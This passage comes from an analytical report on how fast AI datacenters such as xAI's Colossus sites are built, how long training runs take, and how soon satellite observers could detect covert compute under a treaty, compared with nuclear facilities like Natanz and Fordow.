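The generators probably saved much less than five years at this site. TVA approved 150 MW in November 2024, and MLGW reported in May 2025 that xAI was receiving it. If xAI had relied on the grid alone, the full cluster would have started two to eight months later than it did, assuming the utilities had moved as fast without a running cluster to supply. xAI helped by building a substation itself, which *The Factory That Changed Everything* says took 97 days, against the 12 to 18 months MLGW usually needs. The post's completion date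 of August 2024 is doubtful, because MLGW still described the substation as newly constructed in May 2025.

The computing equipment came nearly ready to run. Dell and Supermicro, two server makers, assembled the racks in their own factories, and each Supermicro rack held 64 chips and the pumps for its cooling water. Crews in Memphis still had to position roughly 1,500 racks, connect them to power, water and the network, and test them. That is far less work than wiring 100,000 chips on site, and it explains how xAI could go from the first rack delivery to the first training in the 19 days that Nvidia reported. The 19 days do not cover the remaining racks, which kept arriving for weeks.

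xAI also had chips at a time when every large technology company wanted them. Hetzner reports that it took over some that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. Without a supply of chips, an empty factory and a fleet of generators would have been of little use.

Finally, much of the work overlapped. Server makers could assemble racks in one state while electricians worked on the building in another, and the first hall could train a model while the others were still empty. Reactor builders can overlap far less of their work. xAI also began work six weeks before the announcement and switched the cluster on before TVA had approved the main power supply.

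A typical AI datacenter costs about $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). An owner with billions of dollars' worth of chips on order loses money every month they sit idle, so the extra expense of rented generators and night shifts looks small by comparison.

None of these methods required new technology, but they worked better for some things than for others. xAI took another five and a half months to double the cluster to 200,000 chips, reaching that size in February 2025 according to Epoch AI. The second half took longer than the first, even though the shell, staff and suppliers were already in place.

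### Colossus 2

xAI repeated the approach on a larger scale a few miles away, at a warehouse of about a million square feet built in 2023. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to 28 February 2025, a week before the purchase of the warehouse became final. By 19 October the site had power for its first cluster, about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors, equal to some 278,000 H100s. That is just under eight months.

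*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) gives a shorter figure, reporting that xAI went from zero to 200 MW in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to reach the same amount. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells datacenter forecasts. They counted from the purchase on 7 March to 22 August, when satellite images showed 119 chillers (the machines that cool the water or air for the chips) on the site. Chillers indicate how much heat a building could remove, not whether any chips are running inside. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* nevertheless reported the 200 MW as "up and running", a month before Epoch's date for first operation.

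Epoch estimates that the site's IT power, the capacity of the computing equipment alone, grew from 239 MW in October 2025 to 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June 2026. Epoch expects it to reach about 1,530 MW in February 2027.

A site's facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, is typically about 1.3 times its IT power. Colossus 2 therefore passed 1 gigawatt (GW) of facility power between 6 April and 15 June 2026, or 13 to 15 months after land clearing. Musk had claimed that milestone in January, and xAI had projected 12 months. Although up to three months late, Colossus 2 is still among the fastest projects of its size.

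Electricity for the site came from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI bought a disused power station. According to Cleanview, Colossus 2 had no utility power as of May 2026.

### Epoch AI's range for large campuses

xAI, an unusually aggressive builder, converted existing buildings for both Colossus sites. The best public data on other builders comes from Epoch's Frontier Data Centers Hub, which launched in November 2025 with thirteen large American sites. Epoch put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at between 1 and 3.6 years. The low end was xAI's projection for Colossus 2.

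Epoch AI defines the milestones as follows:

- Construction starts with the first visible land clearing or building work, according to satellite images or local permits.
- First operation is the first indication that the site is drawing power, which Epoch infers from documents or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment.
- The 1 GW milestone is the earliest point at which the whole site has that much facility power. The campus may still be far from complete.

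Published build times for datacenters start at an earlier stage of the project than those for reactors, which start at first concrete, so comparing them slightly understates how much faster datacenters are built.

The range was mostly a forecast, because Epoch published it two months before it expected the first of the sites to pass 1 GW, in January 2026. It also covers only the biggest projects in one country, and their owners could pay for speed. Smaller datacenters may take less time because they need less power, or more time because their owners can't outbid larger buyers for transformers.

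Satellite images don't show when chips start running, so Epoch assumes they start 150 days after a building gets its roof, which allows time for crews to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch postpones the date until it is.

The assumed 150 days from finished roof to operation is a reasonable average, but it can be wrong by months in either direction. Colossus 1 had a roof from the start, and xAI went from roadworks to an estimated 35 MW in 109 days. A datacenter that needed only 60 days after its roof was finished would be running three months before the assumed date. An error of three months hardly matters for a project that takes three years, but it is half the build time of one that takes six months.

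### Meta's tents

Meta has found a way to build quickly without starting from an empty factory. Each of the first five buildings at its datacenter in New Albany, Ohio, took two to three years to build, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. In 2026, Meta put up tents beside them. City permits show that it started five of these "rapid deployment structures", each about 125,000 square feet, between April and June, and later satellite images showed all five standing.

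The datacenter may start operating after its tents are up, and no public date for first operation has emerged. Cleanview says the approach halved the time to build computing capacity, which would mean 12 to 18 months instead of two to three years. That is a much smaller saving than one would expect from the tents alone. Power is probably the reason, because the two gas plants meant to supply the site had been under construction for about a year and were still not quite finished when Cleanview wrote.

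Still, the tents matter for detection because they can go up on any flat piece of ground. Much of the speed at Memphis depended on finding a large, modern factory with good electrical feeds, and there aren't many of those.

### SpaceX's plans for 2027

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI and plans to build much faster. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX expects to add about 13 GW of datacenter capacity in 2027, up from an earlier target of 10 GW. They compare this to everything Google has built since 1999. They expect one new building in Memphis to take about five months to construct, and another, just over the border in Mississippi, to take about four.

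These are plans and forecasts. SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction when the article appeared, a little over a quarter of the target. SemiAnalysis had identified sites for more than 9 GW and electricity for just over 8 GW. It noted that SpaceX often settles the power supply after construction has started. For comparison, Epoch expects Colossus 2 to take two years to reach 1.5 GW of IT power.

SemiAnalysis thinks the 13 GW target is possible, and it was right about Colossus 2 when many people doubted that a site could run on its own turbines. But a company can fall well short of 13 GW and still put up individual buildings in four or five months. The speed of a single building matters more for a detection window, and SpaceX has already come close to that pace twice.

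### Delays

Many datacenters are running late. In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that almost 40% of the American projects due for completion that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. The newspaper relied on SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite and checks the images against permits, company statements and interviews.

Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes the article's main example, a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle is building for OpenAI. The plan was for ten buildings and 1.4 GW, with delivery in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed cleared ground for six buildings and construction on one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. A 1.2 GW site in Milam County, Texas, also had one building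 under construction.

The companies denied that they were behind schedule. OpenAI said its building programme was on schedule, Oracle said each datacenter it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", and SB Energy, the developer in Milam County, said its site was on pace to be one of the fastest of its kind. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as delivery. A company can say it is on time if it hands over its first building in December, even if an analyst considers the project late because not all ten are finished. Even so, the images are hard to reconcile with the delivery of 1.4 GW in 2026.

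Builders told the newspaper that they were short of electricians and pipefitters. Utilities were struggling to supply enough power, and the gas turbines that might replace utility power were scarce and needed permits. Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), a summary of the article for investors, adds that more than 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not yet begun construction.

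Two months earlier, the data firm Sightline Climate had warned that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), as much as 11 GW of the capacity due that year had been announced but showed no sign of construction, and a typical build took 12 to 18 months.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) criticized the press coverage based on Sightline's figures. They argued that most of the supposedly delayed projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026 because they lacked customers, equipment or a power connection. Sightline had counted about 5 GW under construction nationwide, but SemiAnalysis found more than that at just two companies. SemiAnalysis's own forecast for construction by the largest companies had changed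 by only about 1% in six months.

This rebuttal is persuasive about cancelled projects but less persuasive as an answer to SynMax, which had looked at sites like Shackelford County that had a customer and a builder. All of these firms sell data to investors, so each has a reason to present its rivals' numbers as naive.

SynMax's later *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) measures delays by comparing progress on the ground with the date in a company's investor guidance or an industry database. By June 2026 it found several projects ahead of expectations for the next few quarters, and about 4.5 GW that had slipped to late 2027. It also found that half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024. That implies at least 16 months from clearing to planned delivery for those projects, which fits Sightline's range.

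All of these percentages measure lateness against a promised date, not build time. For example, the developer of a New Jersey campus for Nebius, an AI cloud company, promised the first 50 MW building in four months, starting in March 2025. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took far longer than putting up the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building was complete in January or February 2026, more than six months late. They still call the build time of 10 or 11 months very fast for the industry.

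The completed building may not have been operating, either. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight with a heat camera over what appears to be the same building. Cooling units covered the roof, but all of them were cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running, although its reported start date was October 2025. SemiAnalysis had treated the arrival of chillers as a sign of delivery and believed that half of the building already had power in December.

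Other projects take years. Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, was due to begin construction in late 2025 and start operating a year later, but it depends on a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, federal regulators opened a full review, and SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029. SemiAnalysis also says that a new developer can need more than four years from buying land to delivering a datacenter.

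Builders outside the United States also miss their dates. Khazna, an Emirati company, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW datacenter in Ajman that would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that a satellite image from that month showed unfinished foundations. Khazna has since moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, about 26 months after the announcement. That is within the industry's usual range of 18 to 30 months, though that range is measured from the first concept rather than from groundbreaking.

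Construction delays give outsiders more time, but they can't rely on them. The slow projects were mostly held up by a pipeline, a permit, a grid connection or an inexperienced developer, and a government or company in a hurry would try to avoid all of these. It would look for an empty building and bring its own generators, as xAI did. It would still need the chips, which a country under export controls might find much harder to get than a building.

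### Datacenter build times compared

Ordinary datacenters take one to three years to build, well below the five-year minimum for a power reactor but not very different from the three years Britain needed for its first plutonium reactor at Windscale. The gap is wider among the fastest cases. North Korea took at most 19 months to fill an existing building with centrifuges, while xAI took three to four months to start running chips in an existing building. Neither figure includes the years spent developing the centrifuges or chips.

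| Facility | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first training | 24 April 2024, roadworks at an existing factory | 22 July 2024, training according to Musk | 89 days |
| Colossus 1, full first cluster | 24 April 2024, roadworks at an existing factory | 2 September 2024, 100,000 chips according to Musk | 131 days |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 28 February 2025, land clearing beside an existing warehouse | 19 October 2025, estimated operation | Just under 8 months |
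| Colossus 2, 1 GW of facility power | 28 February 2025, land clearing | April–June 2026, estimated from IT power | 13–15 months |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 50 MW | March 2025, announcement of the schedule | January or February 2026, building complete | 10–11 months |
| Large US campuses in Epoch's database | First visible clearing or construction | 1 GW of facility power | 1–3.6 years, mostly forecast |
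| Meta's first five buildings, New Albany | Construction | Completion | 2–3 years each |
| Meta's tents, New Albany | April–June 2026, construction | 2026, structures standing | Months, with operation unconfirmed |
| Khazna, Ajman | October 2024, groundbreaking | December 2026, first phase complete | About 26 months, planned |
| Oracle campus, New Mexico | Late 2025, planned construction | 2029, first power | More than 3 years, forecast |
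| SpaceX's gun-range site, Mississippi | Construction | Building complete | About 4 months, planned |

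## How much time remains after a facility starts running

If Musk's announcement was accurate, xAI began training at Colossus 1 on 22 July 2024, after 89 days of construction. It released Grok 3, the first large model it trained there, 210 days later, on 17 February 2025. Someone who first noticed the site on the day training began would therefore still have had most of the detection window left.

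xAI wasn't trying to finish a single model as fast as possible. It was adding chips for much of that time, and Musk said in early January that the main stage of training was already over. A builder in more of a hurry would have less use time, but it would still need some, as the owner of a nuclear plant does.

### From first operation to a significant quantity

A reactor makes plutonium roughly in proportion to the energy it releases, so a small reactor has to run for a long time to make much of it. The operators then have to unload the fuel and let its most intense radioactivity fade before reprocessing it.

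Published estimates of the output of North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon imply that it needs about 16 months of steady running to produce a significant quantity of plutonium, not counting the time for cooling and reprocessing the fuel. North Korea first ran the reactor in 1986 and did not test its first bomb until October 2006, although the reactor stood idle for about eight of those years under an agreement with the United States. The wartime American programme took less than ten months to get from the B Reactor's first chain reaction to the first test of a plutonium bomb in July 1945, with two more reactors running for about half of that time.

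Enrichment is gradual too, because each centrifuge handles only a small flow of gas. Hecker's capacity estimate for the Yongbyon hall he visited implies that it could produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium in about eight months, if the operators set it up for that purpose and began with natural uranium. Doubling the number of centrifuges would halve that time.

The starting material matters even more than the number of machines. Most of the work of enriching uranium goes into the first few percent, so an owner with a partly enriched stock has already done most of it. American officials put Iran's breakout time at a year or more under the 2015 deal. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, put it at one or two weeks. Iran had installed better centrifuges in the meantime, but it had also built up a stock of uranium close to weapons grade. An enrichment hall's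 use time can therefore fall from months to days without any new construction.

### How long a training run takes

The main stage of training a model is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so its length follows from a simple formula:

training time = total computation ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. The chips fall short of that speed mostly because they spend time waiting for data or for each other.

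Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to test the formula. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Each chip has a theoretical speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, and the run achieved about 40% of that.

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (16,384 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40) ≈ 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days

Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours of training, or 78 days on that many chips. Part of the gap is probably downtime, since Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, also from 2024, in a little under two months. It had only 2,048 chips, but the model needed less than a tenth as much computation as Meta's.

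Frontier AI companies now seldom publish how long their training runs last, so figures for newer models are mostly inferred. Two to six months is a reasonable guess for the main stage. Sevilla and colleagues calculated in *The Longest Training Run* (2022) that a run of more than 14 or 15 months makes little sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first.

The number of chips is the easiest term in the formula for a rich owner to change. The table applies the formula to a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for the largest models of 2025, with utilisation held at 40%.

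| H100-equivalents | Comparable site | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 146 days |
| 200,000 | Colossus 1, February 2025 | 73 days |
| 278,000 | Colossus 2, first cluster | 53 days |
| 1,000,000 | A larger campus | 15 days |

Doubling the chips halves the time a run takes, so a larger site also shortens the detection window after the facility starts running. The gain shrinks in very large clusters, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and spend more of their time waiting.

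Getting the extra chips also takes time. xAI took five and a half months to double Colossus 1, longer than the 146 days the original 100,000 chips would have needed for the whole training run. An owner who wanted only that model would have finished sooner by starting at once and adding chips along the way.

AI companies have mostly used additional chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner, which is why runs still last months. A government trying to cross a fixed threshold before anyone stops it would have an incentive to use extra chips for speed instead. Training software also saves copies of the model at intervals, so if the run were interrupted at 80%, the government would still have a mostly trained model.

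### Switching an existing datacenter to forbidden work

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and allows datacenters to do anything else. The owner of a permitted datacenter with 100,000 H100s decides to break the rule. There is no construction to see or orders to trace, so pre-construction lead and build time are both zero and the window is only the training time. By the formula, the run would cross the threshold after 29 days, or after 11 days on the first cluster at Colossus 2.

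The owner might also start with a permitted model just below the threshold. Further training could take it over the threshold in much less time than training a new model from scratch, just as starting with partly enriched uranium shortens the time needed to reach weapons grade.

Running a prohibited job in a declared datacenter is similar to diverting material from a declared nuclear plant, but diversion leaves a gap in the accounts. Inspectors weigh and sample nuclear material, seal containers and keep cameras running, so they can, at least in principle, detect that eight kilograms of plutonium are missing, and the IAEA sets timeliness goals for doing so. A prohibited computing job leaves no such gap, because the same chips stay in the same racks and draw similar amounts of power whether the job is allowed or not.

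Misuse of a declared enrichment plant is a closer match to misuse of a datacenter, since the owner uses permitted machines to enrich uranium beyond the declared level. But the uranium still leaves traces. In early 2023, IAEA inspectors at Fordow found particles enriched to 83.7%, above the 60% that Iran had declared. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent test for datacenters. They would need a record of how the chips had been used, either from equipment attached to the chips or from logs that outsiders could check.

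Fast construction increases the number of datacenters that are built for permitted work and could later be switched to prohibited work. It doesn't shorten the time available to detect a switch, because that period includes no construction.

### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

A single training run is one possible end point for the window. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) uses a later one, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research on their own successors and progress accelerates far beyond human ability. In its scenario, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

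Under Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to datacenters that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most chips sit in datacenters too big to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC lead to most of the others. The team estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. Alexander adds that equipment to monitor what the audited chips are doing would take one or two years to get ready. Until then, the agreement would offer little protection if a permitted site switched to forbidden work.

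The remaining 1.5% could go to a secret project. The scenario's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries act competently. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

The scenario's best-known numbers describe different cases. The AI Futures Project puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the 1.5% left out of the 98.5% figure is 3 million. In the branch that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has only about 500,000, or 0.25%. One reader quoted the supplement's median as 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the project is discovered. The 98.5% figure is therefore close to a worst case for the inspectors, while 500,000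 chips is a fairly modest amount of cheating.

Half a million is a plausible number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had probably moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Getting chips past American customs is easier than hiding them from inspectors in China, since a smuggled chip can go into an ordinary datacenter where an auditor could later count it. But the estimate suggests that tracking chips through manufacturers' records can fail on this scale.

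The authors expect the hidden project to need well over a decade. One reader worked out from the branch that the project would reach AI better than top human experts around 2043, about 13 years after the pause begins, and superintelligence around 2044. In early 2029, visible AI research has about 100 million H100-equivalents, half the world's stock, while the hidden project has a two-hundredth of the computing capacity.

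The time remaining depends heavily on what a treaty is meant to prevent. By the training formula, the same 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 29 days, if the project could house and connect them as one cluster. A treaty meant to prevent any training run of that size would therefore leave about a month to find the site, while one meant to prevent an intelligence explosion would leave more than ten years, by the paper's estimate.

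The day after the release, one team member wrote that the team had had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remained. In the scenario, new technology such as lie detectors makes the team very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Even without that technology, the team thinks a project of this size would very likely be detected, but it is less sure. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the team gives something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening.

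### Objections to the decade

Readers raised several objections when the AI Futures Project published the scenario. The most direct came from a reader who asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what the open industry was about to finish in one year. The plan also requires companies to publish their research, so the hidden team could read nearly every new idea as it appeared.

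The paper responds that computing capacity drives much of AI progress and the hidden project has very little of it. It also proposes that the permitted projects improve mainly by adding chips rather than by finding better algorithms, because a secret team can copy an algorithm but not a datacenter. Some methods are also hard to copy because they only work at large scale or depend on particular hardware.

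That answer is sound if governments can hold back algorithmic research, but several readers doubted that they could. One imagined an overworked regulator trying to work out whether a foreign company's model had quietly become smarter, while other countries copied the technique. He guessed that such a regime could at most halve the speed of progress. The authors had hoped that compulsory publication would discourage research, since a company can't profit much from a discovery it has to share. But researchers like to publish, and one podcast host reported that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, had agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

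Another reader expected someone to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If that happened, limits on giant datacenters would achieve very little. Other participants thought this unlikely, and one estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing.

By contrast, one reader thought most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a hidden project that can't replace them would have few left long before the decade was over. The researcher Tom Davidson worries instead that the plan adds "dry tinder", because the permitted datacenters keep growing throughout the pause. If the agreement collapsed, their owners could switch them to the forbidden research at once. Even the 100 million H100-equivalents doing AI research in 2029 could accomplish in two days what takes the hidden project more than a year. On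 this view, the larger danger is that owners will switch visible sites to forbidden research, and the long window for detecting hidden ones offers no protection against that.

### When the same result needs less computing

The decade also depends on how fast the computation needed for a given result falls. A rough model shows how sensitive it is. Suppose the remaining research would take the open industry one year with 100 million H100-equivalents, and a hidden project has *H* million. Each year, better algorithms let the same chips do *g* times as much useful work. The hidden project finishes after *T* years, when its accumulated work reaches 100 million chip-years at the starting level of efficiency:

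H × (g^T − 1) ÷ ln g = 100

The table solves this for the 500,000 chips in the scenario's branch and for the 1.5 million quoted as the supplement's median.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 67 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 8 years |
| 2 times | 7 years | 6 years |
| 3 times | 5 years | 4 years |

The model is far cruder than the paper's. It leaves out broken chips and assumes that every improvement works as well in a small secret cluster as in a large open one, so it overestimates the project's speed. It also leaves out any help the project's researchers get from their own AI systems, which has the opposite effect.

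The hidden project would take more than ten years if algorithms improved by about 50% a year or less, but they have historically improved much faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. At that pace, the project would finish in about five years. Once algorithms are improving at all quickly, tripling the number of hidden chips shortens the project by only a year or two, so slowing the spread of better methods would delay the project more than finding the last few chips.

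As algorithms improve, an ordinary training run needs less time or fewer chips. If the compute required fell by a factor of three each year for five years, a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run that now occupies 100,000 H100s for 146 days would need only about 400 H100s for the same period. Better chips would reduce the number further. One reader of *AI 2040* guessed that five years of hardware and software gains together could cut the cost of a billion-dollar system to $10 million, or even $1 million.

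*Introducing Plan A* treats this as one of the main reasons not to prolong the pause. Alexander expects that dangerous AI may eventually need only as much hardware as a university department has. Neither side could then be sure that the other had not hidden a few machines. A treaty could lower its computation threshold every year to keep pace, but each reduction would cover more and smaller sites, until inspectors had to look for a few hundred chips in an office building.

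## How soon outside observers notice construction

Watching a known site is much easier than discovering an unreported one. An observer with an address can compare satellite photographs taken a month apart. Finding an unreported site means searching a whole country, where most of the large buildings will be warehouses and factories. Monitoring can only start once a site is found, so discovery determines most of the noticing time in the spare-time formula.

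Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. As Baker describes, the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies and its own more limited information to look for undeclared facilities. It then investigates sites that have already been identified as suspect.

### Revisit time and resolution

Revisit time is the interval between two usable satellite images of the same place. According to Epoch AI, low-resolution images of the large American datacenter sites are available roughly every three days, weather permitting, while high-resolution images are available only sporadically.

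If clouds spoiled half of the low-resolution images, observers would still get a usable one every six days on average, or about twenty during a four-month project. Bad weather tends to last, so some gaps would be several weeks long. The satellites still pass often enough to record the fastest datacenter projects, provided somebody is looking at the right place.

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-metre pixels. The Federation of American Scientists calls an image high-resolution if its pixels are smaller than one metre. The Memphis factory that became Colossus 1 covers about 730 Sentinel-2 pixels, and one of Meta's tents covers about 116, so a new building of either size would show up. But the fans on the cooling towers at Google's datacenter in Omaha are 5.5 metres across, which is smaller than one pixel. Epoch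 needs pixels of about 30 centimetres or less to count fans.

High-resolution images are much rarer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its page on a large datacenter in Inner Mongolia, lists seven. The builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and the latest image is from August 2026, an average of about one image every five months. A four-month project could start and finish between two images. Customers can order new images more often, but only of places they already have a reason to photograph.

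Cost also limits a search. *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT*, a set of informal notes from May 2025 on tracking AI through public information, lists high-quality images at $8 per square kilometre, with a minimum order of about $200. At that price, photographing all of China once would cost about $77 million. A government with its own satellites wouldn't pay the retail price, but its analysts would still have to examine the images.

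### Searching without an address

The Federation of American Scientists concluded in its 2026 study that ordinary optical satellite imagery is "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Recent images are hard to get, and datacenter buildings may be too generic to recognise. Smaller datacenters can also occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings, where the usual outdoor equipment may be missing.

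The informal notes describe a deliberately easy test that led to the same conclusion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had published photographs of the company's Stargate site and said it was in Abilene, Texas. That was enough to find the site, and a $200 image confirmed the location. Google Earth's free images were at least a year out of date, so they showed almost none of the construction.

Epoch AI also begins with clues, which its *Methodology* says come mainly from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. For example, the *New York Times* alerted it to Amazon datacenters in Mississippi. Epoch then searched free images of one county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon datacenter in Indiana. Some discoveries are accidental, as when researchers looking for part of a Meta datacenter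 in an Ohio business park came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

Epoch distinguishes datacenters from warehouses by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Builders usually install these late, so anyone searching for them will tend to find a site after much of the detection window has passed. Cleared land is visible much earlier, but it looks the same whatever the owner plans to build.

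The signs also vary between designs. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as equipment uses more power in the same space. In China, substations are often indoors.

Software that recognised datacenters automatically could let a government check every newly cleared plot in a country each week, which might sharply reduce the time it takes to notice construction. The Federation of American Scientists considers this approach largely conceptual for now, because developers would need a large set of training images and would have to teach the software to distinguish datacenters from other industrial buildings.

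### How build time affects the chance of discovery

Nobody has measured the chance of discovering a secret site in a given month, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If the chance is *p* in every month and the project takes *n* months, the chance that somebody finds it before completion is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The middle column of the table is based on a 10% chance of detection each month. The last column gives the monthly chance an observer would need to find 90% of projects before completion.

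| Build time | Found before completion, at 10% a month | Monthly chance needed to find 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 34% | 44% |
| 12 months | 72% | 17% |
| 24 months | 92% | 9% |
| 60 months | 99.8% | 4% |

An observer who notices most five-year construction projects before completion can still miss most four-month ones. With a 4% chance of noticing a project each month, the observer would find about 91% of five-year projects before completion, but only 15% of four-month ones.

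Observers who find a site before it is finished may still be too late to respond. In the invented example at the start of the report, the neighbours needed 18 months after noticing to interpret and respond, and the plant had to run for 12 months before it produced what its owner wanted. They would therefore have to notice a 60-month project within its first 54 months, and a 12-month project within its first six. With a 10% chance of noticing each month, they would notice the 60-month project in time 99.7% of the time, and the 12-month project 47% of the time. They would have to notice a 4-month project two months before work began, so watching the construction would not give them enough time.

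The formula assumes that the chance of detection is the same every month and that a failure in one month doesn't affect the next. But an observer who misses a site in March will often miss it in April for the same reason. The owner may have put it inside an old factory, or nobody may be looking at that province.

Suppose half of all sites are easy to find, with a 19% chance of detection each month, and half are hard to find, with a 1% chance. The average monthly chance is still 10% at the start, but observers would find only 73% of 60-month projects before completion, instead of 99.8%. The share of 4-month projects they find would fall only slightly, from 34% to 30%. Extra years of construction help observers much less when a site is well hidden, so the simple formula probably overstates how much slow construction helps them.

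### Natanz, Fordow and Yongbyon

The public record on secret enrichment plants is patchy. The date when a government first became suspicious is usually the hardest detail to establish, because intelligence agencies have good reasons not to publish it.

| Site | Start of work | Earliest known official suspicion | Public disclosure | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | Before August 2002, by one account | 14 August 2002 | June 2003, first centrifuge test with uranium gas |
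| Fordow, Iran | 2006, after earlier work in 2002–2004 | "Several years" before September 2009 | 25 September 2009 | December 2011 |
| Kangson, North Korea | About 2002 | Around 2008 or earlier, according to press reports | 2018 | Unknown |
| New building at Yongbyon, North Korea | About December 2024 | June 2025 or earlier | 9 June 2025 | Unknown |

An Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed Natanz at a press conference in Washington. Jeffrey Lewis, founder of the blog Arms Control Wonk, has argued that American intelligence was already watching the site and that the group publicised it rather than discovered it. Either way, the public learned of Natanz between one and two years after construction began, and about ten months before the first test with uranium gas. An American research institute, which had been told where to look, published commercial satellite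 images of the site that December.

Iran built the Fordow enrichment hall inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA that construction had started in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed work there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the site in September 2009, four days after Iran wrote to the IAEA about a new enrichment plant without giving its location. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years.

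If that is true, they may have noticed Fordow within about a year of the 2006 work, while the public didn't learn of it for three years or more. The date the government noticed matters more for the detection window, because a government can act on something it hasn't announced. Even the public disclosure came 27 months before Fordow began enriching uranium.

Independent researchers publicly identified Kangson, a suspected enrichment plant near Pyongyang, in 2018, about sixteen years after construction seems to have started. American intelligence had reportedly known of it for a decade or more by then, but may still have taken several years to detect it.

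The most recent case is at Yongbyon, where satellite images suggest that work on a new building began around December 2024. In June 2025, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that it was monitoring the construction and that the building's dimensions and features were similar to those of the enrichment plant at Kangson. The public heard about it roughly six months after work began, though the IAEA may have noticed it much sooner. Analysts had been photographing Yongbyon for decades, so this delay reflects how well they monitor a known complex and is a poor guide to how soon they would find the same building at an unfamiliar site.

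The table includes only sites that were eventually discovered. If other plants have stayed secret, the true average delay is longer by an unknown amount. The 2009–10 enrichment hall at Yongbyon, for example, stayed secret until North Korea chose to show it to visitors.

### Ajman, stage by stage

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of Khazna's datacenter in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with the company's announcements. The result is one of the few detailed public timelines of a large datacenter outside the United States.

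| Date | Visible from above | Khazna's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some storage units | None |
| 14–15 October 2024 | The outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground | Project announced, ground broken |
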